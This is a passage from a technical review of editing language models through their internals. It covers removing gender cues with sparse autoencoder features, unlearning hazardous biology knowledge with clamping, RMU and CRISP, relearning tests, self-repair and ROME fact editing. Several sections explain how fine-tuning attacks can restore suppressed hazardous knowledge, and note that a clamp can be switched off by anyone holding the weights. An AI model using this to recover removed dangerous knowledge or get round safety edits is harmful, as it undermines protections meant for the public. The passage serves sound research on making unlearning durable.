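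In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 percent is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
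| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT almost eliminated the reliance on gender without using any balanced data. Marks and colleagues could not run the same procedure on neurons because they could interpret hardly any of them. They instead chose neurons by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced data, and the result was still much worse. The comparison isn't exact, since editing 55 neurons is not the same size of change as editing 55 features, and they set the neurons to average values rather than zero.

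The 2024 version of the paper has no random baseline. Removing features drawn at random from the whole autoencoder would be too weak a baseline, because most features are inactive on any given text. Removing a random 55 of the 67 high-scoring features would be a better control, since it would show how much the human judgement contributed beyond the scores.

The gender cue did not return even when Marks and colleagues retrained the linear classifier on the original biased biographies. This is encouraging, but it was not a demanding test of relearning, because the language model stayed frozen and could not rebuild the cue from other components. They also measured only the classifier's accuracy, so they did not test for damage to Pythia's other abilities.

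### Removing biology knowledge from Gemma

Removing knowledge from a model that has to keep answering other questions is harder. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma chat models from Google, using the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted only questions that the unedited model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

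They first studied a single feature that was active on text about natural selection and adaptation, using a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Zeroing the feature had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. When they clamped the feature to between −10 and −15, this probability began to fall. At around −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Clamping as far as −30 did not lower accuracy on unrelated exam subjects.

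The clamp probably did more than erase information, because the model became confident in a wrong answer, whereas a model that had only lost the knowledge should guess. To investigate, Farrell and colleagues kept the selected features as triggers but pushed the activations along the directions of random features. In the newer model, gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and raised the loss on web text more. In the older gemma-2b-it, random directions worked just as well, which suggests that the selected features in that model mainly determined when to disrupt it.

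Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with RMU, a method that fine-tunes a model so that hazardous text produces activations in a random direction while activations on ordinary text stay nearly the same. To clamp multiple features, they discarded any that were often active on Wikipedia text, then took the 10, 20 or 50 most often active on hazardous biology text. Clamping could match RMU's forgetting on gemma-2-2b-it, but it reduced accuracy on unrelated exam questions more, though it seemed to raise the loss on web text less. RMU also had side effects, such as raising the share of questions for which gemma-2b-it chose option A from 25 to 62 percent.

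Farrell and colleagues did not run a relearning test. The clamp leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can switch it off.

### Clamping only on relevant inputs

A feature for a hazardous subject is sometimes active on harmless text, and clamping it there causes unnecessary damage. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, therefore check the whole input before they intervene. They select features whose squared activation is much larger on the text to forget than on the text to keep, and clamp them only if the share of input tokens on which at least one is active exceeds a threshold.

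For WMDP, Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile for Wikipedia text, so about one ordinary text in twenty would still trigger the clamp. On gemma-2-2b-it, the edited model still correctly answered 29.6 percent of the hazardous biology questions it had reliably answered before, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The figure was 50.0 percent with RMU and 59.2 percent with Farrell and colleagues' method. All three methods kept at least 99 percent of the original accuracy on the exam questions, because Muhamed and colleagues compared only settings that met this condition.

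The exam subjects were history, geography, computer science and human ageing, so this test didn't cover harmless biology questions, which are the most likely to trigger the clamp. Human ageing is the closest of the four to biology, and it was the only one in which the edited model's accuracy fell, to 97.6 percent.

Muhamed and colleagues also ran a test in which the two kinds of text were much closer. They fine-tuned the model on the Harry Potter books, then tried to remove the books' content while keeping knowledge from a fan encyclopedia about them. The score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the encyclopedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. The edit reduced word-for-word recall less, from 15.8 to 8.7.

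The relearning test consisted of fine-tuning the models on the WMDP biology questions themselves for ten rounds. Accuracy rose quickly in the model edited with RMU and ended above that of an unedited model after the same training. Accuracy rose slowly when the clamp was applied to a normally fine-tuned model. When the clamp was also active during training, accuracy stayed near guessing for about seven rounds before it recovered, but general exam accuracy fell moderately. These results apply only when the attacker can't remove the clamp, for example when a company lets customers fine-tune a model it hosts.

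### Training the suppression into the weights

A developer who releases a model's weights needs a lasting edit. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) selects features that are active more often and more strongly on the target text than on harmless text from the same field. It then fine-tunes the model to reduce those features' activations on the target text while keeping the model's activations on the harmless text close to the originals. After training, the model runs without the autoencoder.

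On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 68.3 to 30.9 percent with CRISP and to 34.5 percent with RMU. Accuracy on school and college biology fell from 76.8 to 74.1 percent with CRISP and to 67.8 percent with RMU. Fluency also fell considerably with CRISP, though less than with RMU. On prompts about topics such as genetics and infection, it fell from 1.24 to 0.77 with CRISP and to 0.56 with RMU, on a scale from 0 to 2.

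Ashuach and colleagues left open whether the suppressed knowledge could still be extracted. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, tested this using 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. They measured accuracy on each concept and on similar topics, such as other fantasy novels. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned the edited model on a few paragraphs about the concept and asked the multiple-choice questions again.

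They also tested an addition, EMBER, which edits token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. It breaks the embeddings into shared directions and subtracts those that are much stronger in tokens found only in text about the concept. Each cell below gives multiple-choice accuracy, then accuracy when the model writes the answer itself.

| Model and edit | Concept | Similar topics | Concept after relearning (multiple choice) |
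|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 73.3% / 52.3% | 89.2% / 81.9% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 32.9% / 2.1% | 70.9% / 41.9% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP and EMBER | 29.2% / 10.1% | 82.0% / 69.1% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 84.4% / 67.1% | 92.4% / 79.3% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 36.9% / 4.8% | 76.6% / 43.4% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% / 10.8% | 79.2% / 56.0% | 52% |

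CRISP looks much less precise here than in the original experiments. It roughly halved the accuracy of written answers on similar topics. Relearning restored about four-fifths of the lost multiple-choice accuracy on Llama and just over half on Gemma. Overall, selecting features did not make the forgetting last longer than it did with RMU, where accuracy after relearning was 70 percent on Llama and 56 percent on Gemma.

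Adding EMBER helped with both problems. Suslik and colleagues also ran a good control to check whether EMBER's choice of directions mattered. They added random noise to the same token embeddings, scaling it to the size of EMBER's edits and then tuning its strength. On Llama, noise alone reduced multiple-choice accuracy on the concepts from 84.4 to 76.9 percent, while EMBER alone reduced it to 45.8 percent.

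Editing embeddings can still damage ordinary uses of a word. After Suslik and colleagues combined EMBER with another feature-based method to remove Valentine's Day from Llama, the model fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film, though it could still describe the scent of a rose.

### Features that serve several purposes

Some of the side effects probably occur because a single feature can respond to unrelated subjects. Ashuach and colleagues examined the Gemma features that CRISP had selected as hazardous biology. An automatic description linked one to flowers, but it was also active on text about how viruses replicate. Another, described as being about financial crises, also responded to poisonings and terrorist attacks. Suppressing such a feature on all text would affect both subjects. CRISP reduces this risk by suppressing the features only on the target text.

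Even a feature with one clear meaning can serve harmless purposes. One of the selected features was about vaccines, which matter in ordinary medicine as well as in research on biological weapons. Farrell and colleagues' feature for natural selection is another, since a model needs that idea throughout biology.

The same problem occurs in image generators. According to *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), different concepts share many features because autoencoder training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity but not the separation of concepts. Suppressing one concept can therefore damage others. The paper proposes training the autoencoder on labelled concepts and pushing their features apart, so engineers need to know in advance which concepts they want to separate.

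### Does it matter which features engineers choose?

Most of these methods choose features that are active on the unwanted text, but such features may have little effect on what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect by steering, which here means making a model bring a given concept into its replies. It compared autoencoder features with simpler methods on 500 concepts at each of several layers. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is low if any of them is low.

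One simple baseline is to steer along the difference in means, which is the average activations on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. This doesn't require an autoencoder. Another is to ask for the concept in the prompt. The table gives scores for two layers of Gemma-2-9B, including later results from Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Tested by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
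| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, unfiltered | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, filtered by output score | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues attribute the poor result for autoencoders partly to the choice of features. They distinguish input features, which detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which make the model write particular words. For example, one feature was active on the word "primary", but strongly amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". Amplifying an output feature for hair produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

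The output score measures how much amplifying a feature on a neutral prompt raises the probability of its associated words. Few features were strong on both input and output. Input features were most common in the first half of the model, and output features in the last third.

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but this compares their scores with those of Wu and colleagues. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the gain was 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. Filtering also drops every concept whose feature has a low output score, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts than the other averages in the table. The output score is still informative, since keeping random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement in a related test on Gemma models.

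Jørgensen and Hansen later came close to the fine-tuning score by matching features to topic labels on Stack Exchange posts and filtering the features by output score, though prompting still did better. They too kept only the best matches, up to 50 per collection of posts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores worked poorly across several tasks and steering methods. One concept can be split among several features, so keeping only the top-ranked ones may miss others that would work about as well.

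These experiments mostly measured how well a feature adds a concept, so they are only indirect evidence about suppression. Farrell et al. and Muhamed et al. worked at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, where input features are common. A feature at that layer that steers poorly can still help detect when to intervene.

The choice of features affected forgetting in Muhamed and colleagues' experiments. When they applied the clamp to every input, their activation-based score gave 8 percent lower accuracy on hazardous biology than Farrell and colleagues' selection by frequency, at similar general accuracy. But 20 features chosen just by searching the automatic descriptions for "Biology" also outperformed RMU and Farrell and colleagues' method, given a suitable threshold for when to clamp. Deciding when to intervene may therefore matter more than ranking the features precisely, although Muhamed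 and colleagues found the threshold by trying several values, which favours their method.

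## Pruned concepts that return after retraining

Fine-tuning often brings back what engineers have removed from a model. For example, the models that Orgad and colleagues pruned largely regained the ability to give harmful answers after training on 30 examples. It is harder to tell whether a model kept the removed ability in some hidden form or learned it again from the new data.

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez traced the return of one concept, place names, in three small language models: DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model for named-entity recognition, the task of marking the people, places and organisations in a text. They scored every neuron by how much its average activation on place names differed from its average on other words. They then deleted the highest-scoring half of the neurons in each model and retrained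 it on the same task.

The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of real names it finds. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Model and deleted neurons | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, highest-scoring half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
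| DistilGPT2, highest-scoring half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely within two epochs of retraining. Its F1 on place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 after pruning, then rose to 0.941 after retraining. Pruning the neurons for people's names gave nearly the same pattern.

The random control casts doubt on the attribution scores. In DistilGPT2, the only model for which Lo and colleagues report this control, deleting random neurons lowered F1 more than four times as much as deleting the supposed concept neurons. They write that this is expected because random neurons probably don't hold concepts critical to the task, but in that case deleting them should do less damage. After retraining, DistilGPT2 also scored higher than it had before pruning, so it probably hadn't finished learning the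 task when it was pruned. An unpruned copy with the same extra training would have been a better standard for full recovery.

To see where the concept went, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again after retraining. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of high-ranking neurons fell from 22 to 9 percent, while layer 4's share rose from 14 to 20 percent. In DistilGPT2, the largest share moved from the last layer to the one before it, and in GPT-2 the concept spread more evenly. However, some neurons will always rank highest, whether or not the model has relearned anything. The DistilGPT2 figures are also inconsistent. Before any pruning, the last layer held 26 percent of the high-ranking neurons in the concept experiment but 7 percent in the random one.

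The words that activate individual neurons are more convincing evidence. One neuron in DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic", a mixture of old and new. Neurons that came to represent the concept tended to have responded to similar words before, though Lo and colleagues caution that the link is loose.

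Based on this experiment, a company that fine-tunes a pruned model on data containing the removed concept should expect the concept to return. But the experiment can't show that the concept was still in the model after pruning, because the model could have relearned it from the roughly 7,000 labelled place names in the retraining data. The concept returned within two epochs, but the original fine-tuning took only three, so recovery was not clearly faster than learning the task for the first time.

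### Testing on facts that the retraining leaves out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a stricter relearning test for unlearning (training a model to forget). They start with facts that can't be inferred from one another. For instance, knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. They train the model to forget all the facts, fine-tune it on four fifths of them (628), and test it on the remaining fifth (157). If the model answers those correctly, it must have retained them through the unlearning.

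Their definition of removal is equally strict. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the original model and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the edited weights should be no different, apart from chance, if the true answer had been 1949. High accuracy in the relearning test shows that information remains. Low accuracy doesn't prove that it has gone, since a better attack might still find it.

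Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. The other trains the model on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger chose settings that reduced accuracy by at most 5 percent on knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

For facts from the model's original training, retraining restored accuracy to at least 88 percent of what an unedited model scored after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because guessing among four options gives 25 percent. If the unedited model scored 70 percent, for example, an edited model at 88 percent of that would score about 62 percent, which is 81 percent of the margin over guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep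 fell to 25 percent, retraining restored much of the removed knowledge.

The results differed for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 percent, close to guessing, but after RMU it remained high. Experiments that insert facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from the original training.

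The birthdays also provided a check that the retraining data doesn't leak the test facts. A model that had never seen the test birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent on them after training on the others. Such checks matter because some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, as Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*. Lo and colleagues' retraining on the same task has this weakness.

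In another check, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the suppressed facts were still present. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, but retraining on some of these raised accuracy on the rest to 83 percent.

The test might miss facts hidden in different parts of the model. It also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because training on some examples helps with others. None of the three methods used attribution scores to choose components, so the 88 percent figure may not apply to pruning.

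### Neurons that hide knowledge

The sign of an attribution score can help distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored each neuron by input times gradient, using the probability of the correct answer instead of the loss.

Neurons that promote the answer have positive scores, and those that suppress it have negative scores. The positive scores should shrink if unlearning erased a fact, but if it only hid the fact, they should remain while new negative scores appear.

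When Yang and colleagues removed facts about celebrities from a small chat model, the negative attribution scores grew more than the positive ones shrank under most unlearning methods. The new suppressing neurons were mainly in the parts of the attention heads that determine which earlier words to draw on. Later training can disrupt these neurons and let the original knowledge affect the output again.

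The proposed remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference. When a neuron has a negative score, the penalty discourages that score from changing between consecutive training steps. The method therefore has to reduce positive contributions instead of adding negative ones.

Yang and colleagues tested relearning in two ways. They fine-tuned the model on a tenth or three tenths of the removed facts and tested it on the others, or they fine-tuned it on 1,000 unrelated instructions. They counted only questions that the edited model had answered wrongly, so every method started at zero accuracy. The table shows percentage accuracy after retraining for SSIUU, plain gradient difference and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to treat the unwanted answers as bad ones.

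| Model | Method | A tenth of the facts | Three tenths of the facts | Unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gradient difference | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NPO | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SSIUU | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

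SSIUU did best in every column and preserved the facts the model was supposed to keep slightly better than either alternative. On Llama, accuracy on those facts was 89.2 percent before unlearning, 84.7 percent after SSIUU, and 81.0 percent after gradient difference.

Some of these figures do not show that knowledge returned. The questions had three options, so a model that had lost the facts and was guessing again would get about 33 percent right. The Llama results after training on unrelated instructions are all at or below that level, whatever the unlearning method, so they are weak evidence for Yang and colleagues' claim that harmless fine-tuning restores the facts. The scores of 48 and 55 percent after training on some of the removed facts are much better evidence that knowledge returned.

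SSIUU also had a smaller effect on TOFU, a set of facts about fictional authors that the model first had to learn by fine-tuning. After retraining on a tenth of the removed facts, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 31.8 percent with SSIUU and 45.4 percent with gradient difference. After training on unrelated instructions, the two methods were almost equal, at 21.1 and 21.0 percent.

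Hiding a fact can leave a pattern that helps reveal it. Yang and colleagues read a provisional prediction from each layer and compared the scores of the right answer and a random wrong one. After gradient difference, the right answer scored higher only about 20 percent of the time in some later layers, compared with 50 percent by chance. Someone who knew this could choose the lower-scoring answer in those layers and be right about 80 percent of the time. After SSIUU, the right answer scored higher close to 50 percent of the time.

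### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

Nobody can check directly whether a large model's weights still encode a fact. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough for their weights to be interpreted. A typical network took 16 true-or-false inputs, divided into four groups of four, with each group representing a concept. It had to output yes if every input in at least one group was true. A neuron that detects a group has large positive weights on that group's four inputs, so the groups can be identified from the first layer's weights.

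Kodama and colleagues removed one group by gradient ascent, task arithmetic, or distillation. Li and colleagues had also tried the first two methods on GPT-2. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on only the other groups. Kodama and colleagues then fine-tuned each edited network for 60 steps and counted how many could again detect at least 80 percent of the cases from the removed group.

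| Method of removal | Retrained on the removed group | Retrained on all groups | Retrained on the other groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Task arithmetic | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The recovery in the last column is surprising because the retraining data contained no examples of the removed group, and the groups shared no inputs. When groups shared some inputs, recovery from retraining on the other groups alone rose to 83 percent after gradient ascent and 100 percent after task arithmetic.

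The difference between the methods comes from how much they changed the weights. After gradient ascent and task arithmetic, the weights pointed in almost the same direction as before, so the edit had barely changed how the network encoded the group. The distilled networks encoded the group in a new way that bore almost no resemblance to the old one.

Kodama and colleagues also checked whether the concept returned only because retraining disturbed a fragile set of weights. They measured what share of each weight change during retraining lay along the line between the edited and original weights. After task arithmetic, the average share was at least 0.91 in every test, and at least 0.96 when they retrained on unrelated groups. A random change to four weights would average about 0.42. The measure doesn't distinguish moving toward the original weights from moving further away, but the return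 of the concept suggests the weights were moving back.

Distillation is therefore an effective remedy in this setting, although the distilled networks still learned the removed group within about 17 steps when retrained on that group alone. Distilling a large language model this way would be expensive because it requires training a new network from random weights.

Siddiqui et al. (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that the distance between the original and edited weights helps to predict how well a model resists relearning. In their experiments, a model trained from scratch without the removed examples did not recover its accuracy on them, which stayed at 50 percent. This suggests a trade-off for attribution-based pruning. Deleting a few thousand well-chosen weights limits collateral damage, but it leaves the other weights unchanged, so fine-tuning may need only a small change to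 restore the behaviour.

The form of the retraining text matters too. Researchers had often assumed that harmless text revives removed knowledge when it covers a related topic. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using a Llama-2 chat model trained on TOFU's invented authors. They made the model unlearn ten of these authors, then tried to recover the ten full names by training it on one of two sets of questions. One set asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the removed questions.

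The questions in the same form restored the names far more effectively. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on different authors restored the names within a few steps, while training on the same authors restored none. This happened even though the questions about the same authors could contain the names the model had to produce.

Yoon and colleagues explain why removed answers return by comparing the standard phrasing in each answer, such as "The full name of the author born in Kuwait City is", with the name itself. Unlearning raised the loss on the phrasing much more than on the name. Retraining on similar sentences restored the phrasing, and the name then returned too.

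To keep any single phrasing from dominating, they have a language model paraphrase the removed questions before unlearning. With 50 steps of gradient ascent on these varied questions, the names did not return. The model also forgot the names sooner, so the training did less damage elsewhere. For the authors it was supposed to remember, its combined score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31 with paraphrasing and 0.16 without. For real authors, the score was 0.49 instead of 0.40. A score of 0.31 still suggests considerable damage, since the model had been trained on those authors. The main relearning test used the original question form, so it doesn't rule out recovery through more varied text.

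Attribution scores could have the same problem when every calibration example follows one template. Paraphrasing the examples would be an easy precaution, though Yoon and colleagues tested paraphrasing only for training.

### Edits along dominant directions

Some changes to a model's activations are easier to reverse than others. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used principal component analysis to find the directions along which Llama-3.1-8B's activations vary most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of that change. Changes along the many minor directions were smaller but more resistant to relearning.

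Their simplified mathematical model gives the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations along direction k, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. When relearning has reversed 90 percent of the change along one direction, the formula predicts that it has reversed only 2.3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Text on similar subjects varies along the same dominant directions, so fine-tuning on some of the removed facts also affects the others.

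Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, a method they call Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). They added MCU to MLP Breaking, which trains the feed-forward layers to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient before each update.

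The table gives accuracy in Deeb and Roger's relearning test, where 25 percent is guessing. The second column is the original model's accuracy.

| Removed knowledge | Original model | MLP Breaking | With MCU | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 55.8 | 52.0 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Historical dates | 68.4 | 51.5 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

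MCU alone lowered accuracy after relearning by only 1 to 4 points. CIR accounted for most of the reduction, and adding MCU to it lowered accuracy by a further 3 to 9 points. With both techniques, accuracy after relearning was close to guessing on biology and about six points above guessing on the other two sets. General exam accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the original 65.1 percent, so the combination was fairly precise as well as durable.

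As a baseline, Xiao and colleagues subtracted the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones. Accuracy after relearning was 37.6 percent on cybersecurity and 29.7 percent on biology, no better than with CIR alone. The benefit therefore depends on which directions they remove. It also depends on how many they remove, since removing only two gave 36.7 percent on biology, worse than not using MCU.

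### Self-repair without training

A behaviour can also survive an edit because other parts of the model compensate immediately, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. This self-repair involves no training. Removing an earlier component changes the input to later layers, and some of them then contribute more to the original answer.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the predicted word's score when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when later layers can respond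 to the replacement.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a training technique that randomly disables components, to which an earlier hypothesis had attributed such backups.

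Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the final score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

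Some of the repair comes from simple rescaling. Before predicting a word, the model divides its final activations by a number S that grows with their overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the new divisor S′ is smaller too and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If a word has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for around 30 percent of self-repair.

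Self-repair makes ablation-based attribution scores too low for components that have backups. McGrath and colleagues point out that a model may compensate best for its more important components. Their low scores can then mislead engineers in the same way as the zeros for max(a, b). Gradient estimates can have the same bias, because the slope of the output with respect to a component includes the response of later layers.

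The direct effect avoids this bias but omits a component's effects through later layers, so neither measure is enough alone. If a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, it may have backups, and the remaining components need rescoring after it is deleted.

The value that replaces a head's output also affects the result. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in a 160-million-parameter model on the words to which it contributed most. Setting its output to zero triggered the rescaling every time, while substituting its output from another text did so 91 percent of the time. For another head in the same model, zeroing sometimes raised the score of the right word even though the head had been promoting it. An engineer relying on that measurement would wrongly conclude that the head had been lowering the right word's score.

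## Changing facts at the layers that store or read them

Engineers sometimes want to replace a fact instead of removing it, for example when a footballer changes clubs. Retraining the whole model would be expensive and could damage other knowledge, so many editing methods try to locate the layers that retrieve the fact and change only those.

### Causal tracing and ROME

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that damages the input and then repairs one place in the network. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it on GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran each prompt three times. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model normally predicts "Seattle", and they saved its activations from this clean run. They then added random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which usually made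 the model lose the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the clean activation at one token and one layer:

tracing effect = P(Seattle, noisy subject, one activation restored) − P(Seattle, noisy subject)

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the tracing effect is 0.4.

Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers, where the model forms its prediction, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where a single activation recovered up to 8.7 points. At this subject token, feed-forward layers had an effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject as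 the model reads its name, and that attention later carries these facts to the end of the prompt.

They used this result to design ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix W in one feed-forward layer. ROME treats W as a memory that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value W · k, representing what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME averages the subject's key k\* over short texts that end with its name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and writes the new pair into the matrix:

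new W = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − W · k\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ · k\*)

C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and the formula uses it to limit interference with other memories. The new matrix returns exactly v\* for k\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ · k, so the side effect depends on how far the two keys overlap. For example, if C is the identity matrix, both keys have length 1 and their overlap k\*ᵀ · k is 0.6, the other subject's output shifts 60 percent as much as the edited subject's.

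Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts they wrote for this purpose. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one, for prompts in the original wording and for paraphrases. The last column shows how often the model still preferred the old answer for similar subjects, for which that answer remains true.

| Method | New fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
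|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but also spread it to similar subjects. Knowledge Neurons, which chooses individual neurons by gradient-based attribution, barely changed the answers. Of the three editing methods, only ROME did well on every measure. However, volunteers found its text somewhat less fluent than text from a model fine-tuned under tighter limits, a side effect that did not show up in these scores.

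ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases best when made at layer 18, near layer 15, where restoring a single activation had the largest effect. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts. However, both results were averages over many facts, and such averages can agree even if tracing doesn't help an engineer choose where to edit a particular fact.

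### Whether tracing predicts successful edits

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine different layers in turn and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved in the new answer's probability P:

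rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

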